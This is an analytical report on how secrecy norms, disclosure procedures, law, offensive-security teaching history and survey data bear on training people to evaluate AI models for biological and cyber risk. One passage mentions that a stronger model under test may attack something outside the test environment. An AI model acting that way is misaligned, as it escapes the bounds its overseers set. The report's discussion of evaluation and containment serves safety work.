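One way to handle a risky conversation is to change the subject without explaining why, because an explanation might draw attention to the hazard. This may well prevent a leak, but the person who raised the subject doesn't learn where safe discussion ends, which a future evaluator needs to know.

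Bakerlee and Alexanian openly treat beginners differently. They write that the case for engaging with hazardous information changes once somebody is in a strong position to use it to reduce risk, which usually happens later in a career. They think the best default is to refrain, "especially when starting out". This advice is more or less the fourth link of the claim, since people are supposed to reach the sensitive material only once they are established, and presumably through others who already have it.

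This evidence covers only one course. The guidance states that it is not an official policy, and a course on pandemics might have left out the testing of AI models anyway. The guidance also doesn't try to change how biologists train. It tells students worried about a laboratory project with some potential for misuse that most life-science research has such potential, and that they probably shouldn't panic if their project is no worse than a typical thesis. The biologists who write SecureBio's questions learn their skills in the same kind of laboratory.

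### RAND's forms for deciding what to publish

RAND's framework is for professionals who produce sensitive findings, whereas the BlueDot guidance is for beginners. Atanda and colleagues wrote it for RAND's biosecurity centre because they found no practical procedure for deciding what to disclose. They reviewed the literature, consulted colleagues, and tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects. The paper has not been peer reviewed. It covers research on AI in biology, so it applies to people who build tests.

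A lead researcher fills in the first form while writing the proposal. She states whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. If not, most of the remaining questions about harm don't apply. Otherwise, she describes the information, who might misuse it and how much harm they could do, what would reduce the risk, and what benefits the world would lose if nobody did or published the work. The form typically takes less than 30 minutes to complete.

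If the centre's leaders approve the project, she completes a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint. The delay gives her time to see what the work is producing. On four questions she rates the likelihood of misuse. She can answer "I don't know" to others, which cover matters such as export control and whether anyone would detect an attack early. The form takes about an hour. At the end she completes both forms again, usually much faster because she can copy most of her answers. The forms should take less than three hours over the whole project.

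The second form also produces two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for consequence. The likelihood scale, adapted from one that US intelligence analysts use, runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and the consequence scale runs from negligible to catastrophic. Reviewers average and adjust the answers, then use a five-by-five grid to place the project in one of four risk groups.

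| Risk group | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research; no restriction |
| Intermediate | Do the research; publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research; share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In difficult cases the leaders can convene an independent review entity of experts from inside and outside the organisation. It gives a second opinion, but the leaders make the decision.

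Atanda and colleagues work through a hypothetical study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, an intermediate risk. If the study were a benchmark, its builder could publish the models' scores but perhaps not the questions, the answer key or her method for writing them, which are the parts an employer would most want to see. A procedure that takes a researcher a few hours of form-filling can therefore remove most of her public portfolio, even at intermediate risk. Her name would stay on the paper, but whether that is enough for employers depends on how well they can judge a test they can't read.

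The grid also has a technical weakness, which Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. Its lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01% and a 1% chance of misuse. If misuse would kill a million people, expected deaths are 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, but two such projects would fall in the same square. For unlikely but terrible outcomes, Atanda and colleagues recommend calculating the expected harm directly. This matters for evaluators because much of their work concerns such outcomes.

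The two scores estimate only harm, which in the previous section's inequality is the damage from people who misuse the information. The benefit from the evaluators it might help to train appears, if at all, in the written answers, which the leaders are also supposed to weigh. But a number is easier to compare and defend than a paragraph, and I suspect that reviewers short of time will mostly go by the scores.

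### What the law adds

The custom of discretion would matter less if the law already forbade the same things. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) warns that researchers "may risk inadvertently violating" security laws or the weapons conventions, especially with uplift studies. The 2025 edition made the stronger claim that testing is "often prohibited". The 2026 warning names no statute, and the relevant laws vary widely in how directly they apply to evaluators.

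Biological weapons law mostly concerns physical material. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges states not to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification. The US statute that implements it, section 175 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to develop or possess an agent for use as a weapon, or to possess a kind or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A person who only writes test questions possesses no agent. A researcher who had novices make a real agent might end up with something the statute forbids, and it would be risky to rely on good intentions as a defence, so researchers use harmless proxy tasks instead.

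Another US statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. It does not cover an honest lecturer with an ordinary class. British law is stricter about information, because collecting material likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the collector has a reasonable excuse. Academic research can count as an excuse, which helps a university evaluator more clearly than a hobbyist who builds a benchmark at home.

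Export controls can restrict evaluators' work further by limiting whom a team can hire. Under US Commerce Department rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same US office. The rules exempt published information, ordinary university courses and research whose results scientists normally publish. A team that voluntarily keeps its answer key secret as a precaution may lose these exemptions. If the key contains controlled information, the team may then need a licence before a foreign colleague can see it.

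Such controls can also apply to publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch H5N1 team, to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. The law is less settled for AI models. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) suggests that future legislation could treat weapons-relevant output as controlled data when a model gives it to a foreign recipient, but this is conjecture.

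Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a field where law imposes the limits that custom imposes in biology. The US Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, so information can be restricted without an official marking it first. On the government's reading, a private physicist who invents a good test question about weapon design may therefore have created something she can't lawfully share. The government tried to enforce this reading in 1979, when it obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question. A shortage of people able to test AI models on nuclear weapons would be very weak evidence about professional norms,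 because the statute would be enough to explain it.

### How far people follow the rules, or go beyond them

These documents show that biosecurity has a norm of discretion, and that it sometimes applies to work close to an evaluator's. We can't tell from them how many people follow the norm, or how many avoid things that nobody has forbidden.

A university has good reason to err on the side of caution when its researchers declare whether their work is risky, and it may well do so with a virology question set too. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who wrongly declares that her work isn't risky may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work isn't risky. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false certifications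 could expose institutions to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A researcher who wrongly declares that her work might be risky faces more paperwork and a review of about 90 days.

Earlier restrictions seem to have spread beyond the obvious cases. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American dispute, reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research also stopped. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says the new policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be too loose or too strict. But these are effects of government policy on laboratories, and they don't show that professional custom has the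 same effect on people who write tests.

One way to find out is to ask the people who have to interpret the rules. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety practitioners understood and judged the 2024 policy, and researchers could study test builders in the same way. A RAND proposal could also help. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing totals from their reviews, which would show how often a benchmark's methods section was removed.

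The check would be even simpler for the BlueDot guidance. Researchers could give former participants a list of topics and ask them to mark the ones they consider off limits. The guidance lists published methods for testing what a language model knows about anthrax as safe, so anyone who marked those methods would be following a stricter rule than the one Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote.

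## What happened when universities taught hacking

The anti-virus industry used to have a norm much like the one in BlueDot's pandemic course. Anti-virus staff took apart viruses that others had released, but many thought nobody should write new ones, even to learn. In 2003 the University of Calgary openly rejected this norm, and other universities have since gone further. Offensive security therefore offers some evidence of how training and misuse change when teachers stop keeping attack skills from students.

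### The virus-writing course at Calgary

The University of Calgary announced a course called "Computer Viruses and Malware" in May 2003. Students would write viruses, worms and Trojan horses, take existing ones apart, and study the law and ethics of malware (software designed to do harm). The professor, John Aycock, argued that people who know how attackers think can build safer software, and compared the course to medical research on SARS. A manager at the anti-virus company Sophos replied that he wouldn't fight smallpox by creating a deadlier strain (Fisher, *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class*, 2003).

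Calgary wasn't the first to do this. The Los Angeles Times (2000) had described about 30 students writing viruses under Fred Cohen at Sandia, an American national laboratory. Cohen is usually credited with first using the word "virus" for computer programs. But Calgary advertised its course, and that caused the trouble.

*College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003) reports that people at Georgia Tech, the University of Michigan and the University of Hong Kong asked about taking Calgary's class. The class was open only to graduate students and fourth-year undergraduates in Calgary's own computer science department.

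*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the safeguards. Students spent about a fifth of the course on law and ethics before they could enter the laboratory, and they had to sign a legal agreement. They worked in pairs on machines that ran only if both partners had logged in, so anyone who wanted to misuse one needed an accomplice. The laboratory was a locked brick room with cameras and no outside network connection. Students could not carry phones or disks past a line of bright tape on the floor, and Aycock made sure they saw him leave his own phone behind. Every malicious program had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the laboratory or after December 2003. When the course ended, technicians wiped the disks.

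Aycock and Barker based their first draft of the laboratory rules on Canada's biosafety guidelines, because biologists had decades of experience with dangerous material. Outside reviewers, including some anti-virus researchers, checked the plans. Aycock and Barker admitted that they hadn't measured how well the non-technical safeguards worked.

Two closely linked groups of anti-virus professionals, AVIEN and AVIEWS, condemned the course in a joint statement. eWeek reported that they called teaching such skills "completely unnecessary" because students could dissect the many viruses already in circulation. Ford and Allen report in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* that more than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course. Sophos and Trend Micro, another anti-virus company, said they would not hire anyone who had taken it.

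Some critics argued that the course was dangerous however secure the laboratory was. Robert Vibert, who spoke for the two groups, told ITBusiness.ca (*Computer science class has students make malware*) that a student could go home and write a slightly different virus without copying anything. Pete Lindstrom, a security analyst, made the same point to InformationWeek (*University Defends Virus-Writing Class*) by asking whether the university would also erase the students' brains.

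Others argued the course was useless. Graham Cluley of Sophos told Times Higher Education that none of his colleagues who stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a virus. Fisher reports that most technicians in anti-virus laboratories had taken an interest in the subject and learned through experience. If so, the companies were defending the way their own staff had trained, largely in-house.

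The hiring boycott was a more direct barrier than a missing portfolio. Calgary's students could tell employers what they had done, but some employers had said they would refuse to hire them because of it. One graduate, Reg Sawilla, still went to work at a research agency of Canada's defence department. He said in *Controversial course teaches spyware writing* (Gaudiano, 2006) that having written malicious software helped him judge whether his proposed defences would work.

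Calgary refused to drop the course and later gave it a regular number in its catalogue.

### Spyware in 2005 and Sonoma State in 2007

Aycock's next course, in 2005, had students write spam and spyware, as he describes in *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry*. Undergraduates needed a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4.0. They also had to write a page on why they wanted to take the course, and a committee judged it. Aycock admitted at most 16 students and checked their identity at lectures. In one pair of assignments, students wrote spyware, exchanged it with classmates, and then wrote software to detect and remove every sample. In another pair, they did much the same with bulk email and a spam filter.

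The response to the spam and spyware course was more favorable than the response to the virus course. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reports that the head of SurfControl, an email-filtering company, said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how such programs worked. An executive at Websense agreed, while one at Clearswift thought the course would tempt students to misuse their skills. The industry was split, and in 2006 representatives of McAfee and Sophos were still vowing never to hire Aycock's students. Spam and spyware may have seemed less alarming than viruses because they don't copy themselves. Aycock rated the laboratory as medium-security for this reason, compared with high security for viruses.

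Aycock defended the course by comparing what attackers and defenders need. A would-be spammer could find bulk-mailing software in four minutes with a search engine. An organised account of the whole subject, including the defences, was much harder to find, and Aycock had to assemble his from almost 200 sources. Bostrom's attention hazard is a reason to worry about this kind of selecting and ordering. Aycock's reply is fairly good for spam, because an attacker needs only one working tool while a defender has to know most of the tools in use. It would be weaker in a field where attackers had no ready-made tools and needed someone to organise the knowledge.

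George Ledin of Sonoma State University in California argued more broadly in a 2005 essay that computer science students should study viruses and worms in circulation and also write their own, since "reading a book is not enough". He wrote that few universities did this because professors thought the material was dangerous and feared being held responsible for what their students did with it. Most professors had also never studied a worm, let alone written one. Publishing more material does not immediately fix this lack of experience, because someone who understands the material still has to teach it.

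Ledin taught his course in the spring of 2007. *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (Schneier 2007) reported that no new malware escaped and that the course had produced no supervillains, and concluded that teaching the subject was plainly sensible. But it also reported that no student had written a virus as a class project, so the first year's record is not evidence of whether it is safe for students to write them. Some students later designed malware, and *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education* (Sullins 2014) shows one testing his own on a closed network. Sullins, a philosopher who taught the ethics part of the course, had students justify their projects ethically and write a personal code of conduct.

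### Whether teaching attacks improves skill or increases misuse

The best testimony that Calgary did no harm comes from Ford and Allen, who disliked its method but wrote in 2008 that Aycock's classes and students appeared to have caused no immediate damage. In their own malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology, students had to agree not to write malware. Aycock himself said in 2006 that he knew of no student who had misused the material.

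However, a clean record in small classes is weak evidence. If each student has a probability p of later misusing the course, the chance that none of N students does so is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Even if none of the 160 students in ten full classes of 16 had misused the course, the true rate could be nearly 2%. This also assumes that every misuse is discovered, although a competent virus writer would try to stay anonymous. And Calgary chose its students carefully, so we can't infer from its record how an unscreened class would behave.

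The evidence on skill is no better. Ford and Allen knew of no real study that had tried to measure how well different ways of teaching about malware worked. They thought that writing viruses probably did help students learn, mainly because restricted knowledge is exciting and excited students remember more, but that the drawbacks outweighed this benefit. In their own course, students wrote harmless programs, each showing one technique that real malware uses, and experimented with simulations of how malware spreads. The students did well in exams, and Ford and Allen heard of no incidents. But exam results from one course can't show whether a different course would have taught the students more.

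Research on hacking courses in general has grown since then. In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, Hynninen reports a common view that teaching attacks produces better results than teaching only defence. He found that warnings about students turning to crime were mostly anecdotal, and that few studies had looked at how responsibly students used their skills.

Hynninen analysed 110 essays that students at a Finnish university of applied sciences wrote at the end of an introductory course, between the 2019–20 and 2022–23 academic years. The students described what they had learned and how they might use it. Hynninen found defensive skills or knowledge in 82 essays and offensive ones in 54; some essays contained both. Students wrote about learning to defend systems in 64 essays. In only four did they describe learning a practical hacking skill without making clear whether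 they would use it ethically.

These numbers are reassuring, but they can't settle either question. The students were writing for course credit, to a teacher who had taught them to think about ethics, and few people planning a crime would mention it in coursework. Hynninen coded all the essays himself, and there was no comparison group. The essays also record only what students chose to say about their skills, which doesn't measure how well they could protect a computer.

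A better study would randomly assign students to write malware or to spend the same hours dissecting existing samples. Both groups would then try to detect and remove malware they had never seen, and the graders would not know who had taken which course. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation), researchers would need about 64 students in each group, or eight classes of Aycock's size. Several universities could run this together within a year or two. Measuring misuse would be far harder, because even thousands of graduates might include only one offender.

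Teachers have become much bolder since more than 160 professionals signed a letter about a course taught to advanced students in a locked room. Less than 20 years later, in 2022, Hynninen put his lectures on YouTube. His students took the course early in their degrees and needed little or no experience of computer science. Their exercises included building a phishing site, cracking passwords and creating ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

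Some universities stayed cautious for longer. *Defense against the dark arts* (2008) describes a course that grew out of a plan to teach computer viruses. Its designers shaped the course to avoid the controversy over having students write viruses. The industry's disapproval therefore influenced what some universities taught for a time, even though it failed at Calgary.

### Open coursework and a classified summer

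The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, trains students through a mix of openness and secrecy. In May 2012 it began designating universities as Centers of Academic Excellence in Cyber Operations. Students take ordinary university courses in subjects such as reverse engineering (taking software or hardware apart to learn how it works and where it is weak). Some then spend a summer with the NSA. The agency said it would hire these students as temporary employees, and that they would have to pass background checks and obtain top-secret clearances (NSA 2012).

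NSA (2014) noted that many universities already taught the required topics, but not in a single programme. The agency was therefore organising scattered open material on cyber operations into a course, roughly as Aycock did for spam. Few organisations know more about the benefit of having more trained people or the help this might give to attackers, and the agency evidently judged that the benefit was greater.

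The first four schools were Dakota State University, the Naval Postgraduate School, Northeastern University and the University of Tulsa. There were 13 by July 2014 and 21 by 2020, according to NSA's *CAE-Cybersecurity Designated Institutions and Resource Centers* (2020). Alliance for Fort Gordon's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity Designation Ceremony* (2026) gives a total of 23, only two more than in 2020. It also gives a total of more than 400 schools with the equivalent designation in cyber defence, up from 303 in 2020.

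Stricter rules for Cyber Operations are a likelier explanation for this gap than secrecy, because both kinds of school teach in the open. NSA's *Designation Requirements and Application Process For CAE Cyber Operations (CAE-CO)* (2022) limits applicants to four-year and graduate institutions. It requires a programme firmly grounded in computer science or engineering, along with evidence about teachers' qualifications and students' work. Community colleges can qualify in cyber defence but not in Cyber Operations. Eastern Washington University became the 22nd school with the Cyber Operations designation in early 2026, after a process that lasted from June to February. The Spokesman-Review's *EWU earns rare NSA accreditation* reports that the university also had to show it could screen out students who might misuse their training.

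The NSA doesn't seem to publish how many students the programme has reached. Enrolment at Eastern Washington grew from 24 students to 58, then 84, then 100. If the other schools fall within that range, the 23 schools together have about 550 to 2,300 students at a time. Far fewer reach the classified part, a 12-week internship. In one summer during the pandemic, the Naval Postgraduate School hosted a group of 24 interns, though they may not have been the whole class.

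The need for a security clearance also limits who can apply. In the application round that closed in September 2025, the internship was open only to US citizens eligible for a clearance, with a grade average of at least 3.0 and courses in programming, networking and operating systems, according to Fastweb's *CAE in Cyber Operations Summer Intern Program*. The NSA selects most of its student recruits up to a year in advance. The clearance requirement comes from government classification rather than professional custom.

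The programme is a useful example for evaluators because little of its training is closed. A student spends years on open coursework and, if selected, 12 weeks on material that outsiders may not see. She starts those weeks able to program and take software apart, so her supervisors don't have to teach her the basics. Twelve weeks probably don't make anyone an expert in secret operations, but the programme suggests that a field can do most of its training before the closed apprenticeship.

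### What a newcomer can learn and show today

In 2026, a person can start learning offensive security without joining anything. The University of Waterloo (2025) has posted lecture slides on how viruses work and how to detect them. West Chester University's *CSC 497/583 Advanced Topics in Computer Security* has students analyse real malware, and the University of the Pacific lists malware samples and offensive-security references on a public page. Commercial practice ranges such as Hack The Box and TryHackMe let people attack deliberately vulnerable machines over the internet with the owner's permission. The permission matters because practising on a stranger's computer is a crime in most countries.

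Capture-the-flag contests create a public record of the same practice. In the most common format, teams compete to solve the same set of puzzles. In another, each team defends its own machines while attacking the others'. Scoring is automatic, so a student from a little-known college gets the same points as a professional for the same result. Afterwards, many players publish explanations of their solutions. Newcomers learn from these, and employers can use them to see how the writer thinks.

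Contest results are imperfect evidence of skill, because a team's rank doesn't show who did the work and puzzles are tidier than real systems. AI models can also solve many of the easier puzzles, so a good score from an unsupervised contest is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. A written explanation that the candidate can defend in an interview is probably better evidence.

A credited vulnerability report is even stronger evidence. A researcher finds a flaw in real software and reports it privately, and the vendor confirms and fixes it. The vendor's public notice often names her, and the flaw's entry in CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, may name her too. The vendor had no reason to flatter her, so an employer can trust the result without repeating the work. The details stay secret only while the vendor prepares a fix, so she waits perhaps three months before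 adding the work to her portfolio.

Writing puzzles for a hacking contest is even closer to an evaluator's work than solving them. Student clubs write challenges for each other every year, much as AISI's test builders do for AI models. A student who designs a challenge has to decide how hard it should be, check for unintended shortcuts, and make the score meaningful. She can publish the challenge after the contest, which the writer of a confidential biology question cannot do.

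Employers use this kind of record. The Alan Turing Institute asks applicants for one, and Eastern Washington University had to report its students' competition results to the NSA.

### What stays closed

The most valuable work in offensive security is often secret. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. If the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, the finder can sell the exploit to a government or a broker, usually on the condition of telling nobody else. Companies that hire penetration testers generally forbid them to publish what they found. Work for an intelligence agency may stay secret for decades. According to an archived NSA recruitment page, even some of the agency's mathematics interns write technical papers that are published only internally, so other employers can't read them.

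These restrictions mostly exist for reasons other than fear of spreading hazardous knowledge. Brokers want to protect the price of an exploit, companies want to protect their reputations and networks, and agencies must obey classification law. The restrictions would probably remain even if all professional norms about information hazards disappeared.

They also matter less to a beginner than to someone in mid-career. A penetration tester with ten years of confidential work has a gap in her public record, but she can usually fill some of it with certificates, conference talks about general methods, or flaws she finds in her spare time. In biology, the confidential work may be a person's only evidence of evaluation skill.

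### Access to the most capable models

AI companies have recently added a barrier that Calgary's students did not face. OpenAI and Anthropic give the full cyber abilities of their 2026 frontier models only to vetted users, while other customers get versions that refuse the most dangerous requests. This protects the public from attackers who would use the models, but also keeps newcomers from practising on the systems that evaluators most need to test.

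Newcomers can still learn a good deal without that access. They can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run, connect it to a practice network, and have it attempt published challenges. They would learn to build the test environment, keep the model inside it, read long records of what it did, and tell a real solution from a lucky guess or a cheat. They could also make and correct the usual mistakes before testing a stronger model, to which most of these skills should transfer.

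Evaluators who have worked only with weaker models would miss what may be the hardest part to teach. A stronger model may solve a task in a way the designer never considered, or attack something outside the test, and they may not recognise what is happening. They also won't learn how difficult a challenge has to be before the best models fail it. If they test the public version of a stronger model instead, it may refuse, and a low score will show only that the safeguards worked, not what the model could do without them.

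How much this matters depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. If they do so within a few months, newcomers will be practising on slightly old systems, and the loss will be small. If the gap lasts for years, companies and government institutes will be the only places to learn the most important part of the job.

Vetting could also make it harder for newcomers to get hired. A company can check an applicant from a known security firm more easily than a talented student, who may need access to do the work that would get her a job. Universities could vouch for their students and supervise them in a controlled setting, as Calgary did. The NSA's programme now has a Cyber AI designation, open only to schools that already qualify in cyber defence or Cyber Operations, according to CAE Community's *The National CAE in Cybersecurity Program*. If AI companies wanted to give students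 supervised access, these schools would be an obvious place to start.

For now, restricted access seems more likely to slow the last stage of an evaluator's training than to prevent people from starting. The companies could test this fairly easily by publishing how many applicants for full access had no employer in the field and how many of those they accepted. They could also give restricted access to half of a group of trainees and check whether that half later found more faults in a deliberately flawed test.

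### How much carries over to biology

Secrecy hardly blocks the early training of people who test computer systems, and it leaves them several ways to prove their skill, but there is still a shortage of workers. The Spokesman-Review reports that Washington state had 13,027 open cybersecurity jobs and only 78 available workers for every 100 openings. Few of those jobs involve testing AI models, so the figure is weak evidence about evaluators. But a field can evidently teach its dangerous skills openly and still not find enough people, so a shortage of biological evaluators would not by itself be evidence that secrecy had caused it.

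Calgary's safety record is a fairly poor guide to the risks of similar training in biology. Lewis and colleagues recommend asking how much new information would add to what attackers can already get. About 80,000 computer viruses already existed in 2003, so a student's new one would have added little, but a biology student who found a way to make a pathogen more dangerous might add a great deal. The possible harm is also greater in biology. If 1 graduate in 1,000 released a computer virus, the result would be a nuisance that companies could clean up. The same rate of misuse among people who had learned to build a biological weapon could be intolerable, and a class of 16 is too small to show that the true rate is lower.

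Containment is also harder to copy with living organisms than the borrowed biosafety rules suggest. Aycock's students could write an expiry date into their programs, and technicians could erase every trace afterwards, but nobody can rely on a living organism to stop working on a set date.

Ledin thought the comparison with extreme weapons was unfair. He likened most malware to influenza or measles, which many laboratories study, and pointed out that nobody could develop vaccines without studying dangerous viruses. He was right that biologists work with dangerous organisms, but students who learn to grow and study a pathogen safely aren't asked to make it more dangerous, whereas Aycock's students created new malware. Ordinary laboratory training is closer to Ford and Allen's course, which taught people to understand malware without writing it.

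Ford and Allen's method therefore carries over best. They demonstrated one technique at a time with a harmless program, much as researchers use benign proxy tasks in uplift studies. A biology teacher could do the same with baker's yeast or a harmless bacterium, and students would still learn what goes wrong in practice and how to judge whether an answer would work.

Biology could also borrow the contests. Organisers could plant mistakes in laboratory procedures, as OpenAI's question writers did, but use only procedures for harmless organisms. They would keep the answers secret until the contest ended, then publish everything, including the names of the best question writers. This would give the winners public proof that they understood laboratory work and the question writers proof that they could build a test. No information-hazard norm forbids such contests, so if biologists have few of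 them, secrecy is probably not the main reason.

Such a contest wouldn't show who was good at red-teaming a model for weapons risk, because harmless puzzles don't require people to think about misuse. Teaching that skill might take something like the NSA's summer program, in which people who had already proved themselves in public spent a few months on closed material. Candidates would still have to be vetted, and someone would have to pay the supervisors, but the people they taught would already know how to write and grade a good question.

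## Surveys, publication records and testimony from life scientists

Open training would produce few evaluators if the intended biologists did not want to take part. Some life scientists have dropped research because they feared misuse, and others have stopped working on dangerous pathogens because of the paperwork. The best data come from a survey in 2007 and a study of publications in 2010, long before AI companies asked biologists to test chatbots. These data show how scientists react to worries about misuse in their own laboratories, and they may react differently to an invitation to write a test.

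### A survey of 10,000 life scientists

Between August and October 2007, the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of the association's life scientists. They received 1,570 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 15.7%, according to *Results of the Survey*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report on the survey.

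The scientists were asked whether they had changed how they conducted or managed research because someone might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. Some filled in only part of the questionnaire, so 1,744 answered this question. Of these, 260 (15%) said they had made at least one change.

| Change | Scientists | Share of the 1,744 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
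| Decided against working with particular scientists or students | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Moved away from an area of research | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

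The question is useful because it concerns fear of misuse, not regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released* reports that Ronald Atlas, who presented the findings, made the related point that some scientists had acted even without guidelines or government restrictions.

Only 49 scientists had left an area of research, while 156 had talked less about their work. Students pick up a lot of practical knowledge in conversation, so the survey is better evidence that caution limits what newcomers can learn than that it drives experts out. The 72 who avoided particular collaborators may also have trained fewer people, but not always because of a professional norm. Some respondents wrote comments hostile to foreign scientists, which the report's committee found disturbing.

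Scientists who considered their current research open to misuse, the people an AI company would most want to recruit, were more cautious than the others. Among them, 38% had made a change, compared with 11% of the rest. Part of this difference may come from attitude, since scientists who worry about misuse are more likely to describe their own work as open to it.

If all of that 38% also refused to build tests for AI models, an employer would have to approach about 1.6 times as many scientists to fill the same number of posts (1 divided by 0.62). This would be a nuisance for a company looking for 50 virologists to write questions. It would be much worse for a company looking for someone to run a laboratory trial if only five people were suitable and the two best refused.

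Specialists underestimated how many American life scientists had taken steps to protect research that others might misuse. In an informal poll of 59 people at a biosecurity forum in Budapest in March 2008, 43 guessed fewer than ten, and only one guessed more than 250. The survey found 260 among fewer than 2,000 respondents. If scientists are now quietly avoiding AI testing, the people who run the tests may not know about it either.

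Most of the changes reported in the survey came before there was a manuscript to screen, so journals would have seen few of them. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for potential misuse. Authors modified four of them, and two more went unpublished because the authors would not give their full methods.

### How far to trust the 15%

The true share could be much lower than 15%. *Approach*, the National Academies' methods chapter, warns against applying the results to all American life scientists. Only 24,194 of the nearly 65,000 life scientists in AAAS had given it an email address, and nobody could check how those who didn't answer differed from those who did, because AAAS had separated the names from the results. If none of those who didn't answer had changed anything, the share would be 260 out of 10,000, or 2.6%, and the share who had left an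 area of research would be 0.5%.

People close to the subject seem to have been more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly because they could be used as weapons. The committee estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally be doing so at the time, though it suggested the gap might have other explanations, such as work done before registration became compulsory. This bias alone doesn't change the result much. About 24% of respondents with select-agent experience had made a change, compared with 11% of those without it. If those with experience were only a tenth of the total, the overall share would fall from 15% to about 12%.

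The survey may also have missed the people who were most put off. Three-quarters of respondents were still doing or managing research, and scientists who had left research had less reason to stay in the society or answer its emails.

Before writing the final questionnaire, the researchers held three discussion groups of eight to ten scientists each. Some participants knew a great deal about research that others could misuse, but many had only a superficial idea of it, and a norm can't deter scientists who have barely heard of it. Many participants, including some who worried about misuse, were reluctant to give up openness for more security.

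### What security laws did to anthrax and Ebola research

Publication records provide a check on scientists' own accounts of what they did. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, Congress passed two laws that imposed background checks, registration and detailed record-keeping on laboratories with select agents. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control.

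After 2002, more researchers published on anthrax and Ebola each year, and new authors arrived faster than before, which suggests that the new burdens did not frighten people away. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more with each other. Dias and colleagues had expected a few privileged institutions to take over the field, but this did not happen. Elizabeth Casman, one of the team, said there had been no mass exodus of American scientists, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010).

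Later counts of people also show no collapse. US health authorities estimated in 2008 that about 12,000 people, including technicians, were working with select agents. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports more than 13,171 at the end of 2012, though the two counts may not use the same definition.

Authors left the anthrax and Ebola literature more quickly than before, which does suggest some deterrence. This did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The rules may have exhausted people, or the new funding may have attracted scientists who wanted to contribute only one paper. Either way, a field with high turnover has fewer experienced people to train newcomers.

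The other result is that joint papers between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but rarer for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the laws mostly regulated possession of the dangerous organism. Scientists or their institutions may have been more cautious than the laws required, although changes in funders' priorities could have had the same effect.

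Research also became more expensive. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that $1 million paid for an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 but only three afterwards, making each paper 5.7 times as expensive. The laws can't explain all of this increase, because research on the control organism, *Klebsiella*, became about 1.5 times as expensive without any new security laws, falling from 26 papers per $1 million to 17 (CIDRAP, *News Scan*, 2010). Dividing by the change in the control reduces the anthrax increase to a factor of 3.7. Casman put the increase for Ebola at perhaps a factor of two, which the same correction reduces to about 1.3.

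Even the corrected figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Nobody could match individual grants to papers, and funding for select-agent research rose enormously in these years. A new laboratory building can cost millions of dollars before anyone publishes research done there.

The extra money also makes it hard to say how many scientists the laws deterred. The number of authors grew, but it might have grown faster without the background checks. The study does show that a field can attract newcomers despite burdens far heavier than an informal norm of discretion, if someone pays for the work. If AI companies and governments offer biologists enough money to test models, caution about information hazards may not deter many of them.

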